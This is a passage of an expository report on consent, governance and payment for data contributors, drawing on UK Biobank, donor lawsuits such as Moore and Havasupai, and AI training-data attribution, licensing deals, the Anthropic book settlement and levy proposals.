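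Approved researchers mostly work on a secure online platform, using records without names, addresses or NHS numbers. They must publish their findings and return their results so that others can use them. A drug company that finds a link between a protein and heart disease can patent a treatment, but it can't keep the finding secret. UK Biobank (2025) counts more than 18,000 peer-reviewed papers and about 750 patents based on its data. Donors receive none of the patent income, but they benefit from better medicine, as do people who never donated.

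A participant can leave at any time without giving a reason. UK Biobank offers three levels of withdrawal:

| Level | New contact | New health records | Data and samples already given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further contact | Stops | Continue | Researchers keep using them |
| No further access | Stops | Stop | Researchers keep using them |
| No further use | Stops | Stop | UK Biobank destroys them |

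Even the third level of withdrawal can't undo finished research. Our Future Health, a newer British biobank, tells participants this directly in *How can I leave the programme?*. Melham, Briceno Moraia and colleagues (2014) point out in *The evolution of withdrawal* that the right to leave a study "at any time" comes from experiments on people's bodies. A volunteer who leaves a drug trial can stop taking the drug, but she can't remove her data from an average that has already been published.

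### How much choice do donors want?

Study-by-study consent would give donors more control, but it would be impractical for UK Biobank. Between 2012 and mid-2024, researchers on more than 4,000 projects downloaded its data. Each volunteer would have received a request nearly every day for twelve years. Volunteers who stopped answering would drop out of the data, and if they were sicker or busier than the rest, the results would be less reliable.

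Dynamic consent is a compromise. Donors use a website or app to see new projects, change which kinds of research they allow, and read about the results. Someone might allow cancer research, refuse any research by insurers, and ask to be told about new kinds of use. The CHRIS study in northern Italy has used such a system since 2011, with more than 13,000 people. A system like this would leave out many of UK Biobank's donors, though. When the charity needed to reach about 425,000 of them in April 2026, it had no valid email address for about 112,000.

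Surveys suggest that most people would accept broad consent. In 2017, Saskia Sanderson and colleagues reported an experiment with 13,000 patients from eleven American health systems. Each patient read a description of an imaginary biobank. The descriptions varied in how much choice donors had over the research and how widely the biobank shared data. About two thirds of patients said they would join, whichever description they had read.

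People become less comfortable when they think of particular uses. In a 2016 paper, Raymond De Vries and colleagues surveyed a representative sample of Americans and found that broad consent and study-by-study consent were each unacceptable to a substantial minority. People troubled by more kinds of research were more likely to rank broad consent worst. A sensible design might therefore use broad consent with a short list of exclusions, which would take a donor a minute to fill in.

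Few donors leave UK Biobank. About 2,000 people, or 0.4%, have fully withdrawn since it began, and about 10,000 more have asked it not to contact them. Press reports about insurers using the data led to 31 withdrawals, and reports about researchers in China led to 166.

These numbers are good evidence that the volunteers trust UK Biobank, but weaker evidence about everyone else, because seventeen of every eighteen people invited never joined. AI developers also can't use them to justify a default setting, because many chatbot users don't know they are contributing and so have no reason to withdraw. Consent given in 2008 also doesn't settle every question that comes up later. Involve's *Deepening UK Biobank Participant Engagement* recommends a more active role for participants, partly to keep their consent up to date as new uses arise.

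### A leak from the secure platform

In April 2026 an anonymous researcher told UK Biobank that someone was selling its data on Xianyu, a Chinese second-hand marketplace. The charity found three listings that appeared to offer its participants' records. One advertised records on all 500,000 participants, including diagnosis codes. According to the project's lead researcher, a postgraduate student had borrowed a colleague's login and exported the data. The records carried no names, and UK Biobank believes nobody bought them.

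The platform blocked downloads of the original files but let researchers download their own results, and no one checked whether a file labelled as results contained people's records. UK Biobank estimates that checking every file by hand would take more than 80 full-time staff. It had planned an automated system for 2027.

Older downloads are a bigger problem. Until 2024, researchers normally downloaded copies of the data and promised by contract to delete them afterwards. About 1,500 institutions had permission to download data. Roughly 700 have failed to confirm that they deleted it, although their contracts have ended.

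UK Biobank closed the platform on 23 April and wrote to every participant it could reach. By 22 May it had confirmed 158 withdrawals, about one for every 2,700 people it had tried to contact, and another 109 people hadn't decided. Participants were most annoyed that they learned about the leak from the news before UK Biobank told them.

An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre praised UK Biobank for publishing the full report of its own investigation, but the privacy group medConfidential (2026) called the report neither comprehensive nor forensic. According to UK Biobank, three trustees and two outside members of its information governance committee conducted the review with an independent security expert and interviewed two participants. medConfidential therefore had some reason to call for a more independent inquiry.

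Rory Collins, UK Biobank's chief executive, announced in *UKB-RAP* (2026) a phased reopening from September for institutions that had met their duties on training, annual reports and deleting old data. The reopening was delayed. Caixin's *闲鱼泄露健康数据事件溯源 英国生物银行将加强审查* (2026) reports that on 22 October an outside security firm had approved the platform, but UK Biobank was still waiting for the government's permission. The University of Manchester's *UoM UK Biobank Users Dec meeting* (2026) describes a staged reopening.

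The leak shows AI developers the risk of relying on recipients' promises to protect data. UK Biobank knew which institutions had its data and had a signed contract with each, yet it lost track of many of the copies. A custodian has much more control if it keeps the data on its own computers and inspects what leaves.

### What donors have won in court

American courts have been reluctant to let donors own tissue after it leaves their bodies. They have taken complaints about secrecy more seriously.

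John Moore had leukaemia, and in 1976 surgeons removed his spleen on the advice of his doctor, David Golde, at the University of California, Los Angeles. For seven years Moore kept flying in from Seattle to give blood, bone marrow and other samples because he believed his care required it. Meanwhile, Golde used Moore's cells to develop a cell line, which the university patented in 1984. A biotechnology company gave Golde 75,000 shares and agreed to pay him and the university at least $330,000 over three years.

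In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the California Supreme Court ruled that Moore couldn't sue for the taking of his property. It reasoned that he hadn't expected to keep the cells and that the patented cell line was different from what the surgeons had removed. The court also worried that researchers would otherwise risk a lawsuit with every sample they used. But it let Moore sue Golde for hiding his research and financial interests when he asked for Moore's consent, and Moore later settled.

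An AI developer could borrow much of this reasoning, since a model is different from the text that trained it, and a duty to trace the owner of every sentence would stop most training. The ruling on disclosure is less favorable to developers, because a company that invites people to confide in a chatbot, and plans to profit from what they type, also has an interest that it should disclose first. But the company doesn't have a doctor's legal duties, and one that only crawls the web for text has no relationship with the crime novelist.

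The parents in *Greenberg v. Miami Children's Hospital* had children with Canavan disease, a fatal inherited brain disorder. Starting in 1987, Daniel Greenberg and other parents gave a researcher tissue samples and money, and helped find other affected families. The researcher identified the gene in 1993, and the hospital patented it and began charging for tests. The parents had expected a cheap, widely available test, and they sued in 2000.

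In 2003 a federal judge in Florida rejected the plaintiffs' property claim and their claim that the researcher should have disclosed his financial plans. The judge let them pursue a claim for unjust enrichment, which means keeping a benefit that one should in fairness pay for. The two sides settled that year. The hospital kept its income from tests, and scientists looking for a cure could use the gene for free.

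The heating engineer's position resembles the parents'. He gave his help to a shared purpose, and a company now charges for something built partly on it. But the judge relied on the parents' continuing, direct collaboration with the researcher over several years, whereas the engineer had never heard of the AI company.

Donors can't always move their samples to someone they trust more. When the prostate surgeon William Catalona left Washington University in St Louis in 2003, about 6,000 of his patients asked the university to send their samples to his new employer. A federal appeals court ruled in 2007 that the samples were gifts and the university owned them, so the patients couldn't have them transferred, though they could stop taking part in the research.

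The Havasupai, a people of about 650 who live in the Grand Canyon, had high rates of diabetes. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University took blood from about 200 of them. The donors understood that the research concerned diabetes, but the consent form referred more broadly to behavioural and medical disorders. Scientists later used the blood to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's ancient migration from Asia, which contradicts the tribe's own account of its origins. A tribal member learned of these studies in 2003 at a student's presentation.

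The university settled in April 2010. It returned the remaining blood, promised other help to the tribe, and paid $700,000 to 41 members, about $17,000 each. The settlement set no precedent, and the lead researcher maintained that the donors had agreed to wider research. The dispute still shows that a broad consent form can permit a use the donors would have refused if anyone had described it. That use may harm a whole community, including members who gave no blood.

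In 1951 doctors at Johns Hopkins Hospital in Baltimore took cells from Henrietta Lacks's cervical tumour without her knowledge or consent. The cells, known as HeLa, kept multiplying in the laboratory and helped researchers develop the polio vaccine, among much else. Johns Hopkins says it never sold or profited from them, as CBS News reports, but many companies have patented ways of using them.

Henrietta Lacks's estate has sued several companies since 2021, according to Law360's *Henrietta Lacks' Family Still Seeks Justice For 'Immortal' Cells* (2024). The estate's lawyers argued that Thermo Fisher Scientific, which settled in August 2023, kept selling HeLa products long after the cells' origin was well known. Novartis was the second company to settle, according to PBS's *Novartis settles with Henrietta Lacks estate over use of her cancer cells* (2026), and the estate's lawyers date that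 settlement to February 2026. Viatris had settled by mid-March, according to Insurance Journal's *Viatris Settles Lawsuit Over Use of Maryland Woman's Cells in Drug Research* (2026). A case against Ultragenyx remains active, according to Seeger Weiss' *Henrietta Lacks*, a page by the estate's lawyers.

All three settlements are confidential, so outsiders can't tell whether the family received a fair share or a small sum to end bad publicity. They also leave the legal questions open. The family had won a more visible concession in 2013, after scientists published the HeLa genome without asking them. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) agreed to give family members seats on the group that reviews requests for the full data. Donors' relatives rarely get such a say in who uses the material, and it was possible here because there was only one family to ask.

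### Patients who kept control

Sharon and Patrick Terry avoided the Canavan families' problem by agreeing terms before they shared anything. Their two children were diagnosed in 1994 with pseudoxanthoma elasticum (PXE), a rare disease that damages the skin, eyes and blood vessels. Two research groups soon took the children's blood but wouldn't share samples with each other. In 1995 the couple founded PXE International, which built its own collection of blood and tissue from patients around the world.

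Researchers who wanted the samples had to sign a contract that gave the group a share in any patent and a say in how it was licensed. Scientists identified the gene in 2000, and the patent, granted in 2004, listed Sharon Terry, a former college chaplain, as a co-inventor. The group wanted an affordable test more than royalties, and its share of the patent let it insist on one.

PXE International is the best example of donors getting a share of the benefits, a say and a veto. It got all three because the patients were few and organised, and they held samples that researchers couldn't find elsewhere. The radio station and the elders could copy this approach with any recordings that aren't yet online, but the novelist has no such leverage. Patents have also become less useful since 2013, when the US Supreme Court ruled that nobody can patent a natural gene merely by isolating it.

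### Trustees and a share of profits

Ordinary donors need someone who can look after their interests without requiring thousands of separate contracts. In 2003, David and Richard Winickoff proposed in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that biobanks should become charitable trusts. A donor would transfer her interest in the tissue to a trustee, who would be legally required to manage it for a stated purpose, with the general public as the beneficiary. Donors would help oversee the trust and could sit on the committee that reviews research.

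The trustee couldn't sell the collection for its own gain, and creditors couldn't simply take it if the organisation failed. The 2025 bankruptcy of the DNA-testing company 23andMe showed why that matters. Customers' genetic data was the company's main asset, and about 1.9 million of its 15 million customers asked it to delete theirs. (A non-profit led by one of its founders eventually bought the company for $305 million.) The deletion rate was hundreds of times higher than UK Biobank's after the leak. The two groups differ in many ways, but people seem to care a great deal about who will hold their data next.

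UK Biobank follows part of the Winickoffs' design. It is a charity with a public purpose, and its participants have an advisory group but don't elect its trustees. David Winickoff argued in 2007 that donors should form an association with representatives in the charity's governance. The leak has strengthened that argument, because donors on the board would have been well placed to ask why 700 institutions hadn't confirmed that they had deleted the data.

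A trust doesn't by itself bring in money from companies. In 2000 the ethics committee of the Human Genome Organisation, an international association of geneticists, suggested that companies give 1% to 3% of their yearly net profit to healthcare infrastructure or humanitarian work. A company with $2 billion in profit would pay $20 million to $60 million. The committee had no power to collect the money, and no company is known to have paid. The Cali Fund now requests 1% of profits, with almost as little success.

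### Training AI on donated data

Biobanks now supply AI developers as well as medical researchers. Ultima Genomics (2026) announced in October that IMU Biosciences and UK Biobank will turn 80,000 blood samples into a dataset for AI models of the immune system. That month, NIH (2026) joined an American programme to train predictive models of human biology, partly on existing biomedical data. All of Us, an American biobank, is one large source of such data, and NIH (2026) says scientists can use its records on more than 747,000 people.

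A trained model may memorise some of the records it learned from. UK Biobank's Oversight Committee sees "a reasonable prospect" that someone could prompt a model into reproducing participants' data. A biobank that guards its records but lets the model leave freely might therefore lose both. Three institutions have dealt with this risk in different ways:

| Holder of the data | Can approved researchers train a model? | Can the model leave? |
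|---|---|---|
| UK Biobank | Yes | Yes, unless it can reproduce people's records or generate equivalent ones |
| NIH, for restricted genomic data | Yes, if NIH approves the use | Only to other approved users, and researchers can't keep a generative model after the project |
| UK LLC, which links British long-term health studies | Yes, inside its secure system | No |

UK Biobank's *Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) applications and models* lets researchers own and license the models they train, but they must return the parameters learned from participants' data so that other approved researchers can use them. This is a demanding form of benefit-sharing in kind. If the same rule applied to web text, OpenAI would have to hand over the parameters of GPT-6 Astra. Researchers also may not put participants' records into public generative AI. The weakness is that researchers judge whether their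 own models could leak data, although they have an interest in sharing those models.

NIH's *Protecting Human Genomic Data when Developing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools and Applications* (2025) goes further by treating a generative model, including its parameters, as derived from the data, so the restrictions on the genomic data also apply to the model. NIH describes this measure as temporary. Two months later, its *Request for Information on Responsibly Developing and Sharing Generative Artificial Intelligence Tools* (2025) asked for ways to prevent leaks while encouraging innovation.

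UK LLC bans researchers from taking any model out of its system and from bringing in pretrained ones. It wrote in an earlier version of the policy that it wants to prevent accidental breaches of participants' data held in a model's parameters. Keeping models inside the system gives donors the strongest protection, but it also limits the benefit to patients the most, because hospitals can't use those models. UK LLC expects to relax the rules on what researchers may bring in as the risks become clearer.

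None of the three policies covers what should happen to a trained model when a participant later withdraws. UK Biobank's *Participant withdrawals on UKB-RAP* tells researchers to stop analysing or keeping that person's data, except where UK Biobank's policies allow it. Removing the person's influence from a model would take retraining or machine unlearning.

### Recordings of the brain

Brain foundation models have something in common with both biobanks and chatbots. *Training Data Governance for Brain Foundation Models* (Hanley, Yeh and colleagues) explains that developers train these models by hiding a short stretch of a brain activity recording and having the model predict it from what came before and after. Developers can then adapt the model to new tasks with very little extra data. BrainWave, for example, learned to detect early Alzheimer's disease from only five examples.

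Broad consent is hard to apply to a model that can be adapted to many uses. A patient who let a hospital record her seizures for epilepsy research could reasonably expect the recording to be used in other epilepsy studies, and perhaps in studies of dementia. But once it has been used to train a general model, a company could adapt that model to sort job applicants by how well they concentrate. No one would need to request her data again, so no access committee would see the new use.

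Developers also combine data from different sources. Hanley and colleagues describe models that mix clinical recordings, some of them decades old, with data from commercial headsets. Suppose a developer trains a model on thirty hospital datasets, and the patients in two of them agreed only to non-commercial research. Selling the model would break the developer's promise to those patients, but keeping the promise would limit everyone to using the model for non-commercial research because of two small datasets. The developer could avoid this by leaving those two out, but only if records of what the patients agreed to are still attached to the data.

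Hanley and colleagues suggest moving from ownership and copyright towards stewardship, dignity and collective governance. This fits the history of biobanks, where donors have seldom won property rights and have done better when someone had a duty to look after their interests. Stewardship of brain recordings would also have to cover the models trained on them. NIH's policy shows one way to do this. A hospital could license recordings on the condition that the developer seek approval for each new kind of use.

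The patients' hospitals could insist on such terms because they still control many of the recordings. They have less influence over a headset company, which collects data directly from customers under its own terms of service.

### Where the biobank model would fit

An access committee can work only if someone controls the data and can refuse requests, monitor what users do with it, and find a person's records if they withdraw. Hospitals and biobanks can do this with health records, and an archive can do it if it hasn't put everything online.

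AI developers can apply these practices to their users' chats, because they store the chats on their own servers and each chat is tied to an account. A developer could ask new users for broad consent on a separate page, in plain words, with the setting off until they turn it on. It could copy UK Biobank's levels of withdrawal by letting users either stop the collection of new chats and leave the old ones in, or have all their chats deleted from future training sets. It could also publish a list of the purposes for which it trains on chats, as UK Biobank publishes summaries of its research projects.

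Suppose the developer then wanted to use medical chats to build a product that helps insurers predict who will make a claim. A committee could decide that people who agreed to "improving the chatbot" had not agreed to this, and refuse. The committee would need to be independent because, while UK Biobank mostly judges other people's projects, an AI developer would be judging its own, which is too much like letting Golde decide what to tell Moore. An outside board of trustees with the legal power to refuse would be better, preferably with some members chosen by users. The developer would move more slowly and have less data to use, which is reasonable given how private the chats are.

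Biobanks are a weaker precedent for paying people. UK Biobank pays its donors nothing, the proposed share of profits never materialised, and only a few people with unusual cases have received money through courts or settlements. Biobanks justify not paying donors by making results available to all approved researchers. An AI developer that keeps its model closed and its findings secret can't say the same, so it should either share more of what it learns from users or find another way to give something back.

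An access committee decides only who may use data and for what purpose, so it would not give contributors a say in a model's values either.

The biobank model mostly fails for text scraped from the web. Nobody enrolled the people who wrote it or told them how it would be used, and copies are on servers that no committee controls. A data trust might manage new material for a group of writers, but it couldn't recall material that had already been copied. The developer of a closed model does control the model, however, so an independent committee could review risky new uses of it, wherever the training data came from, to protect the people those uses affect.

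Health data can also move from one category to the other. Researchers have accidentally posted UK Biobank participants' records on GitHub, a public site for sharing code, along with their analysis code. UK Biobank searches for these files and has them taken down. If a crawler copies a file first, the donor's consent form, the access committee and the three levels of withdrawal no longer protect that copy, and the donor is in the same position as the engineer.

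## Can the gains be shared with contributors, and how much would each receive?

UK Biobank does not pay its donors, but AI developers already pay some of the people and companies whose material they use. Payments can match what people contributed only if someone measures each contribution, which is difficult when a model has learned the same thing from many people.

### Two measures of a contribution

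A source's leave-one-out value is how much less a model would be worth if the developer retrained it without that source. Suppose a model can learn from three sources. A and B are forums that explain the same boiler repairs, and C is a set of diagrams that makes sense only alongside the explanations. A model trained on either forum alone is worth $6 million, and adding the other forum doesn't change that because it contains nothing new. A model trained only on the diagrams is worth $0, but one trained on the diagrams and at least one forum is worth $9 million.

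If the developer leaves out A, the model still has B and C and is worth 9, so A's leave-one-out value is 0, and so is B's. Without C, the model's value falls from 9 to 6, so C's leave-one-out value is 3. This measure gives the forums nothing, although the model would be worthless if the developer left out both, and it leaves 6 of the 9 unassigned.

The Shapley value, which the American mathematician Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953, avoids this problem. It credits each source with the value it adds when the sources are combined one at a time, averaged over every possible order.

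| Order of arrival | A adds | B adds | C adds |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| A, C, B | 6 | 0 | 3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 6 | 3 |
| C, A, B | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 9 | 0 |
| Average | 3.5 | 3.5 | 2 |

The shares now add up to 9. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) gives the general formula for the share of source *i* among *n* sources:

φ(*i*) = Σ [ |S|! (*n* − |S| − 1)! / *n*! ] × [ *v*(S ∪ {*i*}) − *v*(S) ]

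Here *v*(S) is the value of a model trained on the set of sources S, and |S| is the number of sources in S. The sum covers every set that doesn't include *i*. The fraction is the proportion of orders in which exactly the members of S arrive before *i*.

The formula distributes the whole value, gives equivalent sources equal shares, gives nothing to a source that never adds anything, and lets shares from separate tasks be added together. Shapley proved that no other formula has all four properties.

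Shapley shares are a standard of fairness, though, and don't predict prices. A developer that needs only one of the forums can play them off against each other until both accept almost nothing, and it would never pay more than 3 for the diagrams. Bargaining therefore tends towards the leave-one-out values. If the forums sold only as a pair, the developer would lose the full 9 without them, which is the main attraction of collective bargaining. Someone who argues that developers exploit contributors needs to define a fair share, and could use the Shapley value to do so.

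But the shares depend on who counts as a separate contributor. Suppose forum A is so repetitive that half of it is as useful as the whole, and its owner registers the halves as two companies. Each half now gets 2.25, as do B and C. A's owner collects 4.5 instead of 3.5 without supplying new data, and B loses 1.25. *Faithful Group Shapley Value* (2025) calls this a shell company attack and proposes a formula that gives the same total reward for a group's data however the owner divides it.

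The same difficulty affects the split between contributors and the developer. If all the data count as one party and the developer as another, and neither is worth anything without the other, each gets half. If the chip supplier counts as a third essential party, the data's share falls to a third. No measurement can settle which grouping is right.

### Attribution at full model scale

Calculating exact Shapley values for a foundation model would be prohibitively expensive. The developer would have to value a separate model for every possible set of sources, which means eight models for three sources and more than a billion for thirty. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* (2025) argues for paying contributors but acknowledges that valuing every text is generally infeasible, because it requires training new models from scratch.

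Data attribution methods estimate contributions without repeated retraining. Many compare gradients, which show how each parameter would have to change to make a given text more probable. If a training text and a model's answer call for similar changes, the text gets a high score. *Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) describes a way to estimate Shapley values while a model trains, and the fastest version adds almost no running time. Only the developer can make these estimates during training, so contributors would have to trust its figures or have an auditor check them.

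The software has improved since then. *dattri-LLM* (Liu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) ran several attribution methods on models with up to 110 billion parameters, using just four advanced chips. But each speed test scored only 512 passages of 512 tokens, or about 260,000 tokens in total, and GPT-6 Astra's training text was at least 38 million times as long.

*STRIDE* (2026) tests its method on complete pretraining runs. The largest used 18.2 billion tokens to train a model with 1.38 billion parameters, and the method took 9.9 hours on that model. To check the scores, the researchers used 256 subsets of the training data for each model size and measured how well the scores predicted the effects of training on them. On a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction, two older methods scored below 0.1 at every size. STRIDE did better than any earlier method, but GPT-6 Astra was trained on about 550 times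 as much text as the model in STRIDE's largest test.

Accuracy may be a bigger obstacle than speed. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) taught a model invented facts, so they knew which documents each answer came from. A well-known method called TRAK found about 90% of the right documents when one document stated each fact, but fewer than 10% when 50 differently worded documents did. Another method's score fell from 70% to 45%. Such methods may therefore fail to credit the heating engineer, whose advice about gas valves probably resembles that of hundreds of other people.

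Part of the problem is that the usual gradient measures how much the model could still learn from a text. If the model already gives the correct word a probability of *p*, the gradient shrinks in proportion to 1 − *p*. At a probability of 0.99, only 1% of the signal is left, so the better a model has learned a fact, the less credit the sources of that fact receive. Yu and colleagues removed this factor and scored each document by its few most relevant words instead of the average of all its words. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods, but they used a fairly small model and facts that existed nowhere else.

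Accurate scores for single documents still wouldn't show what to pay a forum for all its posts. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (Matlin, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2026) warns that adding up documents' scores doesn't give the effect of the whole group. In an experiment it describes, Coalson and colleagues looked for the documents that had made a small model toxic. Removing the top-scoring 10% of documents reduced toxicity by 10% at most, and removing half of the documents reduced it by only 33%. Matlin and colleagues add that measuring someone's contribution never gives a developer permission to train on disputed data.

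Developers can therefore use attribution to help find influential texts, but they can't yet use it to set a novelist's royalty reliably. It might work better for dividing money among ten broad groups of data, such as books, news and computer code. To estimate how much each group contributes, a developer could train a small model on each of the 1,024 possible combinations of groups, although a large model might depend on the groups in different proportions.

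### What developers have paid so far

Developers have signed many data deals without measuring anyone's contribution. *The Economics of AI Training Data* (Oderinwale and Kazlauskas, 2026) lists 24 major deals from 2020 to 2025 and finds that seven paid the original creators and nine plainly did not. The other eight were unclear, partial, or a poor fit for the question because, for example, Salesforce bought a whole software company. The list comes from public announcements, and most deals are private.

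Some of the nine are less unfair than they sound. Planet Labs takes its own satellite pictures, so it has no outside creators to pay, and newspapers already pay their reporters a salary. Reddit's deal is harder to defend, because Google pays Reddit about $60 million a year for its users' posts and the users get nothing. Even so, if 100 million people had written those posts, an equal split would give each only 60 cents a year.

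Creators did better when a buyer could count their works and somebody could negotiate for them. Microsoft paid $5,000 a title for a set of HarperCollins non-fiction books, with half going to the author. At that rate, the crime novelist would receive $27,500 for her eleven books. Independent musicians got between €0.30 and €2 a track, and video creators got $1 to $4 a minute for unpublished footage. Journalists at *Le Monde*, helped by their union, receive 25% of the revenue from its AI deals. But most individuals are too small for a developer to deal with, as Oderinwale and Kazlauskas point out, so the money goes to whoever has gathered their work.

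People who make new data on commission are the most likely to be paid directly. Mercor, which connects AI companies with experts in medicine, law and other fields, had annual revenue of about $450 million in 2025 and pays its experts by the hour. The pharmacist is in this position, but her wage depends on what it would cost to hire someone else, not on how much her ratings improve the model.

### The Anthropic book settlement

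Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement is far larger than any licence on that list. Authors sued the company, which had downloaded books from two pirate libraries. On 20 July 2026, a federal judge gave final approval to a payment of about $3,000 per work, according to the Authors Guild's *Court Grants Final Approval of $1.5 Billion Anthropic Copyright Settlement* (2026). She also cut the lawyers' fees from the 12.5% of the fund they had requested to about 6.8%.

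Rightsholders claimed 440,490 of the 482,460 listed works, according to Writer Beware's *Anthropic Settlement Update* (2026). In most class actions, fewer than a tenth of eligible people claim. *Widespread Problems as Authors Receive Anthropic Settlement Notices* (Hershberger, 2026) put the first payment at about $2,203.56 per title. According to the Anthropic Copyright Settlement Website, the first payments were expected to go out in the week of 23 November and make up about 70% of the total, which implies a total of roughly $3,150 per title. An author who shares the money equally with her publisher would receive about $1,575 per book.

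The Anthropic settlement payment is not a price for training. The Associated Press' *Judge approves a $1.5B Anthropic settlement over pirated books* (2026) describes the books as having trained Claude, but Anthropic says that neither pirate library was in the training data of any model it released commercially. Authors gave up only their claims over the past acquisition and copying of listed works. They can still sue over what Anthropic's models write, or over anything the company does in future. The judge approved the amount by comparing it with the legal minimum of $750 for ordinary copyright infringement, not with a book's value for training a model.

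The settlement is still good evidence that somebody can find and pay hundreds of thousands of contributors when good records exist. The administrator reached rightsholders for 99.5% of the works, with help from writers' organisations and more than 170 publishers. Books have better records than the engineer's posts, which have only a username, because books have named authors and contracts that set out how to divide payments.

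### A levy and ten cents each

A government could instead charge developers a percentage of their revenue, without tracing anybody's work. According to Benjamin Todd's October 2026 count, OpenAI and Anthropic together had reached $100 billion in annual revenue. A levy of 0.1% of that revenue, the rate the Cali Fund asks companies to pay, would raise $100 million a year. Shared equally among a billion contributors, that would be ten cents each per year, probably less than the cost of sending it.

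Higher rates help less than one might hope. The last column of this table shows what the novelist would receive if the money were shared in proportion to tokens instead, in a training set as large as GPT-6 Astra's. Her eleven books make up at most one seven-millionth of that set.

| Levy on $100 billion | Raised each year | Equal share for a billion people | The novelist's share by tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
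| 0.1% | $100 million | $0.10 | $14 |
| 1% | $1 billion | $1 | $143 |
| 10% | $10 billion | $10 | $1,430 |

Paying by the token would also have odd results. If the engineer wrote 5,000 answers averaging 150 words, he would get about two thirds as much as the novelist would for her life's work. Someone who filled a website with machine-written nonsense could earn more than both.

The same $100 million looks more useful as a thousand grants of $100,000 to archives, forums and free-software projects than split among individual contributors. There are precedents for raising such money through a levy. Canada has charged one on cassettes and CDs and passed the money to Canadian artists. *A literature review of “lawful” text and data mining* describes a proposal by Tylec and colleagues for an AI scheme similar to the European Union's levy for private copying.

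### Royalties, collective licences and platform funds

Individual royalties would track each person's contribution most closely, if anyone could measure it. Zhang, in *GenAI Systems Should Implement Contribution-Aware Revenue Sharing for Data Providers*, proposes paying for influence on a model's answers. If a user brought in $10 and a provider had 20% of the influence on that user's answers, the provider would get $2. But if the providers' influence added up to 100%, they would receive the whole $10, leaving nothing for chips or staff. A workable scheme would first need a rule for how much of the revenue to share, which attribution can't provide.

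The case for royalties is that they keep paying if a model succeeds. *The Most Expensive Part of an LLM should be its Training Data* concedes that a large company might offer more upfront than royalties would ever bring in, but notes that royalties have no upper limit. *Enabling Fair Revenue Sharing for Data Providers in GenAI Systems* argues that royalties would also encourage people to produce and share better data.

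Collective licensing replaces many contracts with one. Songwriters, for example, join a society such as ASCAP in the United States, which sells radio stations a licence for its whole catalogue and divides the fees among its members. In March 2026 the European Parliament urged the European Commission to help set up voluntary collective licences for generative AI, according to Wolters Kluwer's *Collective Licensing for Gen AI Training* (2026). The International Center for Law & Economics, an American research group, considers lower transaction costs the main appeal of such licences but sees significant hurdles. A 2026 paper in *PNAS* by the copyright scholar Pamela Samuelson examines whether they are feasible for AI training. The law professor Matthew Sag thinks the music model doesn't transfer.

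A radio station can list the songs it played, but a model's answer doesn't come with a list of the books behind it. A collecting society could avoid this problem by paying a flat fee per title, as the Anthropic settlement does. The novelist would do reasonably well from that if her publisher passed on her share. Scientists probably wouldn't, since academic researchers seldom receive direct financial returns, according to *Limitations of current copyright frameworks for large language models*. The paper also warns that if developers had to license everything from a few large publishers, only the richest could afford to build models from scientific papers.

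No collecting society represents people who answer questions about boilers online, but the platform that holds their posts can identify their accounts and could pay them through a fund. Shutterstock, a stock photo site, has sold images and video to Meta, OpenAI, Google and Apple for $25 million to $30 million a deal, and shares some of the money with its photographers. A fund like this is cheap to run, but the platform decides how much to pay and may also be selling AI-generated pictures that compete with the photographers' own.

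### How payment could cost creators their customers

Luo and colleagues, whose economic model shows how paying creators for training data can speed up their displacement, based its payments on Shutterstock's fund.

In the main example, a stronger creator makes work of quality 0.7 and a weaker one makes work of quality 0.4. Buyers' tastes lie along a line between the two creators' styles, and each buyer loses up to 1 unit of value from a poor match. An AI trained on both creators' work has a quality of 0.55, the average of the two, but it matches every buyer's taste exactly. Creators receive 30% of the revenue from their sales and, if the platform pays for data, 30% of the AI revenue, which they split equally. If one unit of value is $100 and there are 1,000 buyers, the formulas give these results:

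| | No payment for data | Payment for data |
|---|---|---|
| Price of human work | $35 | $62.50 |
| Price of AI work | $55 | $55 |
| Buyers who choose the weaker creator | 49 | 0 |
| Buyers who choose the stronger creator | 349 | 75 |
| Buyers who choose AI | 602 | 925 |
| Weaker creator's income | $500 | $7,600 |
| Stronger creator's income | $3,700 | $9,000 |
| Platform's profit | $42,900 | $38,900 |
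| Consumer surplus | $6,200 | $300 |

Without payment for data, the weaker creator's $500 only just covers her costs, so the platform would lose her data if it raised the price of human work. The platform almost doubles that price when it pays for data.

Consumer surplus is the difference between what buyers would be willing to pay and what they do pay. Buyers who switch to the AI work keep no surplus, because the platform charges exactly what the work is worth to them, and those who stay with the stronger creator pay more. The total gain for everyone, after creators' costs, still rises by about 5%, because the AI work suits people's tastes better. The platform loses money by paying, so in this example it would pay only if the law required it.

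Luo and colleagues make strong assumptions to get these results. In their model, a single platform sets the prices of both human and AI work. Its AI can't earn anything without data from its own creators, who withdraw that data if they leave. There are only two creators, they sell at the same price, and the quality of their work is fixed.

These assumptions fit a stock photo site much better than they fit OpenAI, which doesn't set the price of novels and would lose very little if one novelist withdrew. If a platform can keep old data forever, creators might lose their customers without being paid. The model is therefore a poor reason for OpenAI to pay novelists nothing, but a better reason for a government to check how a platform changes its prices after it starts paying creators.

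The main result holds under some changes to the model. Dividing the AI revenue according to quality moves money from the weaker creator to the stronger one but doesn't bring back the weaker one's customers. If the AI takes enough effort to use, some buyers return to her. Luo and colleagues leave open whether payment would keep people making new work. *Market Design for AI* (2026) uses a model of creative production and finds that people lack an adequate incentive to create when developers can use everything for free. If that is right, buyers might lose more in the long run from free use than from the higher prices.

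### Returns to the public

A public body could collect the money and spend it on everyone's behalf. Chan, Bradley and Rajkumar (2023), in *Reclaiming the Digital Commons*, propose a national data trust, run by trustees who represent a range of views and report regularly to the legislature. It would work like this:

1. The trust collects training data from the web, as well as ratings from annotators.
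2. It licenses the data to commercial developers for a percentage of their revenue.
3. It checks that these developers have trained only on its data.
4. It pays the money into funds, for example for artists, for shared resources such as Wikipedia, or for people who lose their jobs to AI.

The trust would have bargaining power that single contributors lack, because a developer can do without any one forum but not without nearly all of the web. The trust could also insist on audits or limits on how people access a model, which would give the public some voice as well as money.

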